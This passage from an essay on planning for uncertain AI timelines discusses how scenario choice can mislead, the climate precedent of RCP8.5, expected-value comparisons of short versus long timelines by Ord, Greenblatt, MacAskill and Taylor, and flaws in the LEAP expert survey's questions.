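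Suppose an analyst studies only a scenario in which terrorists use AI to build a biological weapon. Limiting access to the best models cuts the risk of such an attack from 6% to 2%, so the analyst recommends it. But the limits also give a small group a large advantage over everyone else, which raises the risk that it seizes power from 5% to 8%. If the two disasters cannot both happen, the measure lowers the total risk by only one percentage point. If the risk of a seizure had risen to 10% instead, the measure would have increased the total risk, and the analyst could not have learned this from the bioweapon scenario alone.

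The balance can differ between types of misuse. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it can find and fix bugs cheaply and monitor systems at hospitals and city halls that have no security staff. Restricting access there would hinder the people who need protection. He is less sure about biological weapons, and he sees AI models' built-in refusals as a way to gain time while governments get better at detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders.

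He also sketches a hot mess in which restricting access to AI leads towards war. Job losses turn the public against AI, which slows the construction of data centres and leaves computing power scarce. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and withholds all new models from general use. From then on, only the laboratories and the security services have the best AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. An analyst who stopped the story after the terrorist attack would probably have recommended the restriction.

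Barak's employer sells wide access to AI, though he writes in a personal capacity. His examples show that such reversals are possible, but not how large the effects would be. He thinks some measures would help in most cases, including alignment research, stronger defences against attack, laws against AI surveillance, and giving courts, legislators and journalists good AI. Even alignment research needs checking against the scenario in which a few people seize power, because an AI that reliably obeys would obey them too. Barak worries about a government whose AI tax inspectors would never leak, resign or refuse to pursue its opponents. He would rely on outside oversight to prevent this, so in that scenario alignment research helps only alongside that oversight.

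An easy way to find such reversals is to ask someone who fears a different disaster how the proposal could cause that disaster.

### Stacking convenient assumptions

People can also choose to test a plan in a particular scenario because the plan works there. On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a mostly serious essay arguing that humanity was very unlikely to survive AGI, and warned readers against one response to that belief. In this response, someone whose plan works only if alignment is easy reasons that everyone is doomed anyway if it is hard, so they may as well assume it is easy. When they later learn that the plan also requires rival companies to cooperate, they assume that too, for the same reason.

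Each step looks reasonable, but the probabilities multiply. If alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, companies have a 30% chance of cooperating, and governments have a 30% chance of passing the necessary law in time, the scheme fits only 1.8% of futures, assuming the three are independent. Yudkowsky held that this sort of reasoning could justify staking everything on an unlikely assumption at most once, and he observed that people who reason this way rarely keep count. He also expected survival, if it came, to depend on luck that nobody had specified in advance. The people best placed to use that luck would be those who had kept working on the situation as they found it, and a scheme that needs one particular miracle takes time and money away from that work.

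Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* defends a similar attitude. A losing card player who is realistic about the odds looks for "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and plays to win if one comes. Ladish tells readers not to base their plans on comforting but improbable assumptions, but concedes that talk of outs might encourage them to. That risk is greater with AI than with cards, because a card player can count the cards left in the deck, while someone planning for AI has to estimate the odds and may want them to be good.

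Listing the assumptions with a probability beside each is usually enough to reveal the problem. *AI 2040* openly states its assumption that America makes only good choices, so readers can judge it for themselves. They can't do this when a plan adds a new assumption at every setback.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate research has an example of thousands of people using a scenario without its conditions. In 2007 the IPCC wanted a small set of pathways to cover the range of published scenarios, so that climate modellers could start work before economists had worked out in full what would drive the emissions. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating that greenhouse gases would cause by 2100. In this pathway, global carbon dioxide emissions triple by then and coal use rises fivefold.

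*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that researchers chose RCP8.5 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of scenarios in which governments take no further action on the climate. It therefore assumed no new climate policy, and fossil fuel use that was high even for a scenario without one. Many people left out both conditions and presented it as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who developed the scenarios communicated poorly with the climate scientists who used them. The 90th percentile was also a rank among published scenarios, not a probability.

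Hausfather and Peters (*Emissions*, 2020) asked their fellow climate researchers to stop using the worst-case pathway, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, 2020) replied that total emissions since 2005 had come within 1% of RCP8.5, and that it was also the best match for current policies until the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters objected that lower pathways fitted fossil fuel emissions better. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (*Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, 2020) answered that RCP8.5 fitted total emissions better.

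The two sides were partly arguing about different periods. A good fit up to 2020, or even to 2050, may justify using RCP8.5 to plan a bridge that will need replacing in thirty years, but it is weak evidence about 2100, because pathways that start close together can end far apart. The defenders also called emissions at that level by the end of the century "highly plausible", according to the Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. But *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* later put the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, well below 1%. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the next set of climate scenarios, judge in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such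 emissions "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends.

Treating RCP8.5 as the baseline also made people overrate what climate policy had achieved. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than the new medium scenario, which reaches 2.8°C. Hausfather and colleagues consider the average of the no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, a fairer baseline. Measured against that average, policy and technology would have lowered expected warming by only about 0.7°C.

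But many results from RCP8.5 are still useful. Schmidt points out that a climate model responds only to the emissions it receives, not to the economic assumptions about coal behind them. Researchers who wanted to know what 4°C of warming does to crops or ice needed simulations that got that hot, and in practice only the highest scenario provided enough of them. The last IPCC assessment therefore grouped many results by level of warming, regardless of emissions pathway. The world could still reach 4°C with lower emissions if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2% by 2100 in the medium scenario.

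AI analysts could similarly attach their conclusions to a level of capability instead of a year. A finding about what happens once AI does most AI research might then be as useful in 2035 as in 2027. This approach would work less well than it does for the climate, because the route to a given capability affects who controls the AI and what laws apply to it, as Forethought's three paths show.

Schmidt dismisses much of the criticism of RCP8.5 as bad faith, but he agrees that people misused the scenarios. Consultants and banks treated them as predictions, and people planning for a warmer climate often assumed that one pathway was the most likely. He thinks the misuse was worse because updating the pathways took about ten years.

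### Testing conclusions against contrasting scenarios

The usual remedy for all these errors is to publish several scenarios that differ in important ways. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI developers run short of good data and settle for narrow products. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and come to dominate the market. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows development. In Arms Race, American and Chinese state projects compete. In Takeoff, AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

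The Centre for Future Generations derived these from the nine yes-or-no questions mentioned earlier. To choose the questions, its staff looked for factors that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty, and kept those that were as independent of each other as possible. They dropped public backlash, which acts mainly through other factors such as a treaty, and job losses, which mostly follow from how capable AI becomes. They then checked the answers in pairs and threes and removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not see AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings.

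Comments on the drafts from twenty experts outside the AI industry changed the results. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long standoff was just as believable, so Arms Race now includes both endings.

A set of scenarios like this is good at revealing policies that work in only one of them. One example is a broad ban on open models, which anyone can download. In one ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks the safeguards on such a model, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack retailers and local governments, so a ban would have helped. In the other ending, open models keep prices low and let small communities adapt AI to their own languages, and a ban would have removed these benefits. In Big AI, the American government moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake scandals, and a handful of companies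 tighten their control. An official who had read only the first ending would have missed these drawbacks of a ban.

In the same example, the staff left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. Every future in the set with such a model therefore also has large-scale misuse, which makes a ban look better than it would in a complete set.

The five scenarios are not five independent opinions. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the reviewers, and the staff used the computing-power estimates from *AI 2027* as one of their upper limits. If those estimates are wrong, several of the scenarios could be wrong in the same way.

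Comparing scenarios also does little to separate the effects of conditions from those of interventions. The endings of Plateau share a beginning and differ in whether one company's enormous training run succeeds, which depends mostly on how AI works rather than on government decisions. Comparing them shows how much the difficulty of developing AI matters, but not what any policy would achieve.

The Centre considered assigning probabilities to its futures but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously and not ask which was most likely. Van Vuuren and colleagues also left probabilities out of the new climate scenarios, because estimating them requires judgements on which researchers disagree.

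The best argument for leaving probabilities out comes from Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*. They were replying to Hausfather and Peters, who had also recommended assigning best-estimate probabilities to emissions scenarios. Lawrence and colleagues fear that a single set of probabilities would give planners false confidence. They would look for actions that work across many scenarios, begin with steps that keep later options open, and decide in advance which warning signs should trigger a change of plan. City planners can use this approach to build sea defences that will last more than fifty years without agreeing on how fast the ice will melt.

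If a measure helps in every scenario, nobody needs to know how likely each scenario is, which is useful when experts can't agree. But analysts tend to bring probabilities back in without saying so. Ruling out a combination as implausible is a judgement about its probability, and Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood". Their judgements of plausibility are also conditional, since every scenario assumes that climate change does no damage to the economy that produces the emissions. The Centre's own summary forecasts that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

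If scenarios come without weights, readers will supply their own. Progress is fast in three of the Centre's five scenarios, so someone who treats all five as equally likely will give fast progress a 60% chance, though the Centre chose the scenarios for their relevance to policy. Without weights, readers also have no guidance on how far to revise their views as events unfold. In Plateau, progress has slowed markedly by late 2026, but Barak notes that an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry that year. Plateau should presumably get less weight than it did in 2025, but the set gives no initial weight to reduce.

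When a measure helps in some scenarios and does harm in others, judging it requires estimating how likely those scenarios are, though rough estimates may be enough. Suppose limiting access to the best AI models would lower the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points if progress is fast and raise it by two points otherwise. If p is the probability of fast progress, the measure lowers the overall risk when 4p > 2(1 − p), which means p must be greater than one third. Two officials who put the probability at 40% and 80% can both support the measure, but Anna, who puts it at 25%, should oppose it.

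## When should one plan for a scenario that is not the most likely?

A planner who expects AGI to arrive slowly can still have good reason to prepare for it to arrive fast. In his essay for Forethought, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The volcano probably won't erupt, and drawing up an evacuation plan would not suggest otherwise. But the mayor would be foolish not to have a plan, because it costs little and would save many lives if the volcano erupted.

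### Weight times leverage

Leverage is the good that a given effort would do if a particular scenario came true. The expected value of effort aimed at a scenario S is its weight times its leverage:

value = P(S) × L(S).

Someone who has to choose between scenarios A and B should therefore choose A when

L(A) / L(B) > P(B) / P(A).

If scenario A is a third as likely as scenario B, it is still better to plan for A as long as the same effort would do more than three times as much good in A as in B.

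Anna, from the earlier examples, can show how this works. Imagine that she has a year to spend on one scenario, and that her work would cut the odds of catastrophe in that scenario by a tenth. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 40% risk has odds of 2 to 3.)

| Scenario | Weight | Risk without her work | Risk with it | Leverage, in points | Weight × leverage |
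|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 40% | 37.5% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Middle | 45% | 12% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| Slow | 30% | 4% | 3.6% | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Anna should work on the fast scenario, although she thinks the middle one is nearly twice as likely. If she kept the slow scenario at 30% and moved weight from fast to middle, her best choice would change once the fast scenario fell below 21%. Boris gives the fast scenario only 5%, so he should work on the middle one. Clara accepts Anna's weights but thinks fast progress is much less dangerous. Her leverage in the fast scenario is only 0.9 points, so she should also work on the middle one.

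An onlooker who learns that Anna works on the fast scenario can infer very little about how likely it is. He can infer that she gives it at least about 10%, but only if he knows her leverage figures. Ord thinks this kind of confusion explains some of the disagreement about timelines. Some people talk about the next few years because so much would be at stake if AI transformed the world that soon. Others reply that ten or twenty years is more likely, and by Ord's own estimates both groups are right.

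Anna's leverage is highest in the most dangerous scenario, but leverage rises with danger only up to a point. If a pessimist put the risk in the fast scenario at 95%, cutting the odds by a tenth would lower that risk by only half a percentage point. The pessimist might do better to work on slower scenarios, where the outcome is less certain.

### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a reply to Ord's essay that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines. He gave several reasons to think that effort makes more difference if timelines are short.

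One reason to plan for AI arriving soon is that few people will have worked on its dangers by then, so each of them matters more. If it comes late, governments and many others will probably have joined in. Greenblatt also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, and that most kinds of work do more good when the danger is greater, though he says this depends on his views about the risks. Early arrival is also easier to prepare for, because less will have changed. According to the newsletter Multiplier's summary of his argument, people probably know which companies and countries would build such AI, roughly which techniques they would use, and which politicians would be in office. Finally, he expects people to reason better about a concrete, near-term situation, which resembles Karnofsky's argument for nearcasting.

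These reasons concern leverage, but Greenblatt's probabilities matter too. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Since he doesn't consider early arrival improbable, he needs less extra leverage to justify his advice than Ord would. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, though part of the gap comes from his more demanding definition.

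Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. A related argument is that preparing for early arrival is more urgent, because if AI comes late, people will still have time to prepare for it. But some work for late arrival can't wait because it takes many years, such as building a research field or training people who will later hold senior posts.

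Greenblatt takes most seriously the objection that perhaps much of the effort should go into making the future better, not just into surviving, and that this work may have more leverage if AI comes late. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both.

### MacAskill and Taylor on the value of what comes after

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor develop this objection in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare leverage in three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each one is.

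In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI. Better software drives most of the intelligence explosion, so capabilities rise quickly. Few industries outside software have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. People who work on AI safety are fairly rich, because many of them hold stakes in AI companies, but they don't have time to spend most of the money well.

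By 2035 America probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, particularly if it makes its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leading companies. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as that of early 2026, and takeoff is probably slower. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower still. People may be able to use large numbers of human-level AI workers during the intelligence explosion.

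MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good. Let q be the probability that humanity avoids an AI takeover, and v the value of the future if it does. If a takeover counts as worth nothing, the expected value of the future is q × v, which one can picture as the area of a rectangle. An effort that prevents takeover makes q larger, and an effort that improves the future afterwards makes v larger:

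value of preventing takeover = (increase in q) × v,

value of improving the future = q × (increase in v).

Arguments for short timelines usually consider only the increase in q. But an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth more if the future that follows is better, so a comparison of the scenarios has to include v as well.

To estimate v, they assume that almost all the value lies in reaching a nearly ideal future, and that this requires four conditions to hold. Taylor and MacAskill each estimate the probability of each condition, given that there is no takeover and the earlier conditions hold. In each cell of the table, Taylor's figure comes before MacAskill's.

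| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
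| Value of the future (v) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both authors find the 2035 future the most valuable. By their figures it is worth 29% more than the 2027 future according to Taylor and 54% more according to MacAskill, which they summarise as 30–50%. It is worth 55–90% more than the 2045 future. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which narrows her gap but leaves the order unchanged.)

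The 2027 future loses value mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Taylor puts the risk of such a coup, if America dominates, at about 22% in 2027 and 10% in 2035. The 2045 future loses value mainly because China is more likely to gain a decisive lead, and both authors think such a lead would concentrate power about half the time. A reader who expects America to keep its lead, or who thinks the American government is no safer than China's, has little reason to rank 2045 last.

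MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of how good the 2027 future would be differ almost fivefold, mostly because MacAskill is far less confident that people with good enough values would hold power. This matters less than it seems to, because only the ratios between scenarios affect the choice of target. But the ratios are fragile too. MacAskill and Taylor admit that the 2027 future might have come out on top if they had made the estimates on another day. They think their main contribution is the reminder that v matters at all, which seems right.

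Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policy experts who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on the shorter scenarios when working to prevent takeover, where a shortage of skilled people is likely to be the main constraint. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a slower takeoff could give them time to hire thousands of AI workers. Their resources could also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, which has supported much work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight years at that rate would multiply its money and people by between two and six.

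MacAskill and Taylor tentatively think that people who want to improve the future after takeover has been avoided should lean towards planning for a 2045 arrival, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in that case. Early arrival could be safer than it looks, though, because today's AI models learn from human writing and may therefore be unusually easy to align. People who work on AI safety also have close ties to the leading companies now, and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

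### Where the preferred scenario changes

A researcher and a funder can agree about the odds and still choose different scenarios. In this example, which uses invented leverage figures, both want to prevent takeover, and the only possible dates are 2027 and 2035. The researcher could lower the risk by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by 1 point in the 2035 scenario. The funder, who needs time to spend money well, could lower it by half a point in 2027 or by 1 point in 2035. A future without takeover is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario, which is roughly the middle of MacAskill and Taylor's range.

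If p is the weight of the 2027 scenario, the researcher should aim at it when

2p > 1.4(1 − p),

which means p must be above 41%. For the funder the condition is 0.5p > 1.4(1 − p), so p must be above 74%. If both think 2027 is 25% likely, both should prepare for 2035. At 60% they should part ways, and only above 74% should both aim at 2027.

Taylor's ratio of 1.29 would put the researcher's threshold at 39%, and MacAskill's 1.54 would put it at 44%. The amount of risk the researcher can remove matters much more. The threshold falls to 26% if they can remove 4 points in the 2027 scenario instead of 2, and rises to 58% if they can remove only 1. Someone using this method should therefore think hardest about what they could accomplish in the time available.

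Greenblatt's point about work that carries over can be added to the sum. Suppose that work aimed at 2027 keeps half the value of purpose-built work if AI comes in 2035, while work aimed at 2035 keeps only a tenth if AI comes in 2027. The researcher's condition becomes

2p + 0.7(1 − p) > 0.2p + 1.4(1 − p),

and the threshold drops from 41% to 28%. But if both kinds of work kept half their value, it would go back to exactly 41%. The argument therefore needs the transfer to be lopsided, and it is not enough to show that preparing for early arrival has lasting benefits.

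*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to start long-term projects even if AI begins doing research within a few years, because AI agents could finish them. The post adds that an AI company's leaders, or the agents they defer to, must choose to pursue the project. Researchers with long-term ideas should therefore try to win respect for them early, because an idea that the leading companies ignore will probably get no AI labour.

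### Ord on hedging and betting

Ord's own distribution for transformative AI, published in March 2026, has an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years from the time of writing and a median of 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because he thinks work on AI needs to pay off by roughly the time it is reached. His distribution is broader than Kokotajlo's but has a similar shape.

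Ord thinks people should respond to such wide uncertainty by hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments hedge far too little. He suspects that people who work on AI safety may instead have started to bet, which means acting as though early arrival were certain, but he isn't sure, because nobody can easily see what the whole field is working on.

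Suppose returns diminish so that each doubling of the number of people working on a scenario does the same amount of good in that scenario. The field should then divide its people in proportion to each scenario's weight times its leverage. Anna's figures would put about half on the fast scenario, two fifths on the middle one and a tenth on the slow one. The fast scenario's share is twice its 25% probability, but this split is still a hedge, unlike the bet of assigning everyone to that scenario.

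Ord argues that, for an individual, the chance of being too late is often a smaller problem than it seems. He used to think he had no time to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. He now reasons that the book would keep 80% of its expected value, because he estimates only a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

This sum treats every future as equally important. If an otherwise equally good project that paid off immediately did three times as much good in the early futures as in the later ones, it would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 0.8 for the book. The book would then be worth only 57% as much. Ord acknowledges that neglect adds a multiplier of this kind and can matter more than the risk of being late, but he replies that the best long project is often several times better than the best short one. He guesses that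 when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best about half the time after they allow for timelines.

Ord went further in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value and still be the right choice if it could have ten times the impact. He also warned against choosing a plan to avoid regret. If AI made someone's long project pointless, they would feel like a fool, but they might still have made the best choice given the odds.

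In the same interview, Ord recommended that people specialise, so that the field covers every plausible date without each person having to plan for all of them. Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that staff at leading AI developers should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups agree on how likely each timeline is.

Ord also argues that preparing for early arrival can do harm if AI comes late. Forecasters may lose credibility, as he fears they will if 2027 passes uneventfully. An organisation may compromise its principles to please the politicians or companies now in charge, only for others to replace them. Because such work does harm in the slow scenario, early arrival must be given more weight to justify it. Greenblatt agrees that people should consider these harms, but thinks they are usually small.

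### Counting decisions instead of deadlines

Most of these calculations treat the arrival of powerful AI as a deadline. Trevor Levin, writing in Multiplier, thinks people should instead ask when the most important decisions about AI are made. Some have probably already been made, others will come around the time AI becomes dangerous, and others later, when people decide what to do with it. He calls the spread of these decisions over time the distribution of decision importance.

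Greenblatt endorsed rough figures for it in a conversation with Levin. They fall noticeably later than his timelines for AI capability, with 40% of the importance after 2036. Levin then multiplied them by his own guesses about leverage and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
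| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options are tied, because seven years of work without the degree achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect.

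Decision importance alone slightly favours the degree. Starting work now would cover periods with 60% of the importance, for a score of 60. The graduate would miss the first 15% but count 1.4 times as much in the remaining 45%, for a score of 63. With the leverage multipliers, however, starting now scores 87 and the degree about 61. Levin compares this to a fire, where it is better to turn up at once with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

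He adapted his multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he warns that they may be totally wrong. But this conclusion holds even with a multiplier well below three. If the later multiplier stays at one, the two options are equal when the multiplier for work before 2029 is 1.2, and anything higher favours starting now. The conclusion also doesn't depend heavily on the assumed 40% benefit, because with a multiplier of three the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worthwhile.

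A more serious problem is that Levin's importance figures describe when people make decisions, while the multipliers he applies to them describe futures in which AI arrives early or late. A law passed in 2028 could matter most in a future where AI arrives in 2035, and the multiplier for early arrival should not apply to that future. The adjusted 44% is therefore probably too high as a measure of how much attention the next two years should get.

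### Measured inputs and guesses

Only a very few of these inputs come from measurement, such as the past growth of the effective altruism community and, roughly, the time it takes to publish a book or finish a degree. The value of the future, the risk that one person's work could remove, the importance of decisions in each period and the leverage multipliers are all judgements. MacAskill and Taylor call some of their own figures "illegible guesses". Levin's multipliers rest on a survey, but the survey recorded people's judgements about leverage and did not measure it.

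The weights are also judgements, informed by evidence about AI progress, and they can change quickly. Greenblatt began 2025 with around 25% probability on early automation of AI research. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he considered very short timelines about half as likely as before. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Someone in Anna's position, with a threshold of 21%, would have changed target twice by following him. Since changing jobs or research topics is disruptive, it makes sense to switch only when the weight moves well past the threshold.

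Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to their forecast in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the researcher and the funder in the earlier example both raised their estimates from 25% to 60%, the researcher should switch to the 2027 scenario, but the funder should stay with the 2035 one.

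In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, but also if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

Leverage also changes as the date approaches. When MacAskill and Taylor wrote in January 2026, almost two years remained before the end of 2027. By December only about thirteen months remained, so a two-year project could no longer help in that scenario. If the delay halved what the researcher could achieve there, from 2 points to 1, the threshold would rise from 41% to 58%. In that case, a researcher who thought all year that 2027 was 50% likely should aim at 2027 in January but at 2035 by December.

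## What probabilities do forecasters give to fast and slow AI progress?

Anna's 25% for the fast scenario is invented, but several surveys have asked real people a similar question. Experts' average answers for rapid progress by 2030 range from about 14% to 23%, although the higher figure comes from a question that did not ask for a probability. The leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than the experts do, and recent events have mostly been closer to the leaders' forecasts.

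### The LEAP scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The institute also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

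One question set out three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's pay for the same time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an expert eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
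| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | Slowly load a dishwasher in some modern homes | Do it in any American home, as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

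On average, the experts gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The median answer for rapid progress was 20%, and the middle half of the experts answered between 10% and 30%.

LEAP's rapid scenario describes a level of AI ability at one date. It doesn't specify whether AI reached that level gradually or in a few months, so it is not the same as a fast takeoff. Even if the 23% estimate were reliable, it would not be the probability of a scenario like *AI 2027*.

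### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not give his chance of winning, which is certainly not 55%.

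The blogger titotal, who had earlier found problems in the *AI 2027* timelines model, worked through the arithmetic. Let p be the probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it was, and b the share who would choose it if it was not. Then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

In an example close to the one titotal gives in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%. The expected share is 36%, well above the person's own probability. LEAP scored these answers by squared error, so 36% would also have been the best answer to give. If LEAP had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely future.

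The formula can also be run backwards, to find what someone who answered 23% might believe. The shares below are invented.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

This assumes that people answered the question as written, but many probably did not. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and nothing at the end reminded readers what the question was. One superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some people may have made the natural mistake of giving their own probability, which is the number most readers want, but nobody can tell how many did.

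The institute corrected its report within weeks, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives the institute a definite result to score forecasts against. He said the question also gets useful information from a panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened, because he can still predict how his colleagues will vote. Karger added that the report's main findings had other support.

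titotal accepted this last point but replied that the question was the closest LEAP came to asking whether AI will transform the world soon. He proposed asking for the probability directly and then asking separately how the panel would vote. That seems the right solution, since the institute would still have something to score.

### How much progress counts as slow?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, by 2030 AI can write songs as good as a major label's releases and robots can unload dishwashers. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and put the chance of AI reaching such abilities by then at well under one in a thousand. Respondents had no scenario in which AI barely improved, and starting from such an advanced slow scenario might have raised their other estimates.

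One of the report's authors answered that "best match" covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, as well as futures with more than the rapid one. The author agreed that the report should have included the phrase when giving the results. Some respondents apparently had the opposite objection to Bouchard's, because they thought AI had already reached the slow scenario by 2025.

Later evidence has counted against Bouchard's estimate, at least outside robotics. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by October 2026 actual AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Robotics supports the estimate better, and Bouchard noted that forecasts on the site Metaculus did not put a reliable household robot before 2032. A world with superhuman mathematics and clumsy robots fits none of the three scenarios well, so panellists could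 reasonably vote differently in 2030 even if they agreed on every fact.

The concern about wording is also reasonable in general. In an earlier survey by the institute, people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as being struck by lightning. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' dates for full automation differed by more than sixty years depending on whether the question was about all "occupations" or all "tasks". Nobody has shown that LEAP's scenarios had an effect of this size. To find out, the institute would have to give some panellists a different set of scenarios and compare the answers.

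### What economists expect if progress is rapid

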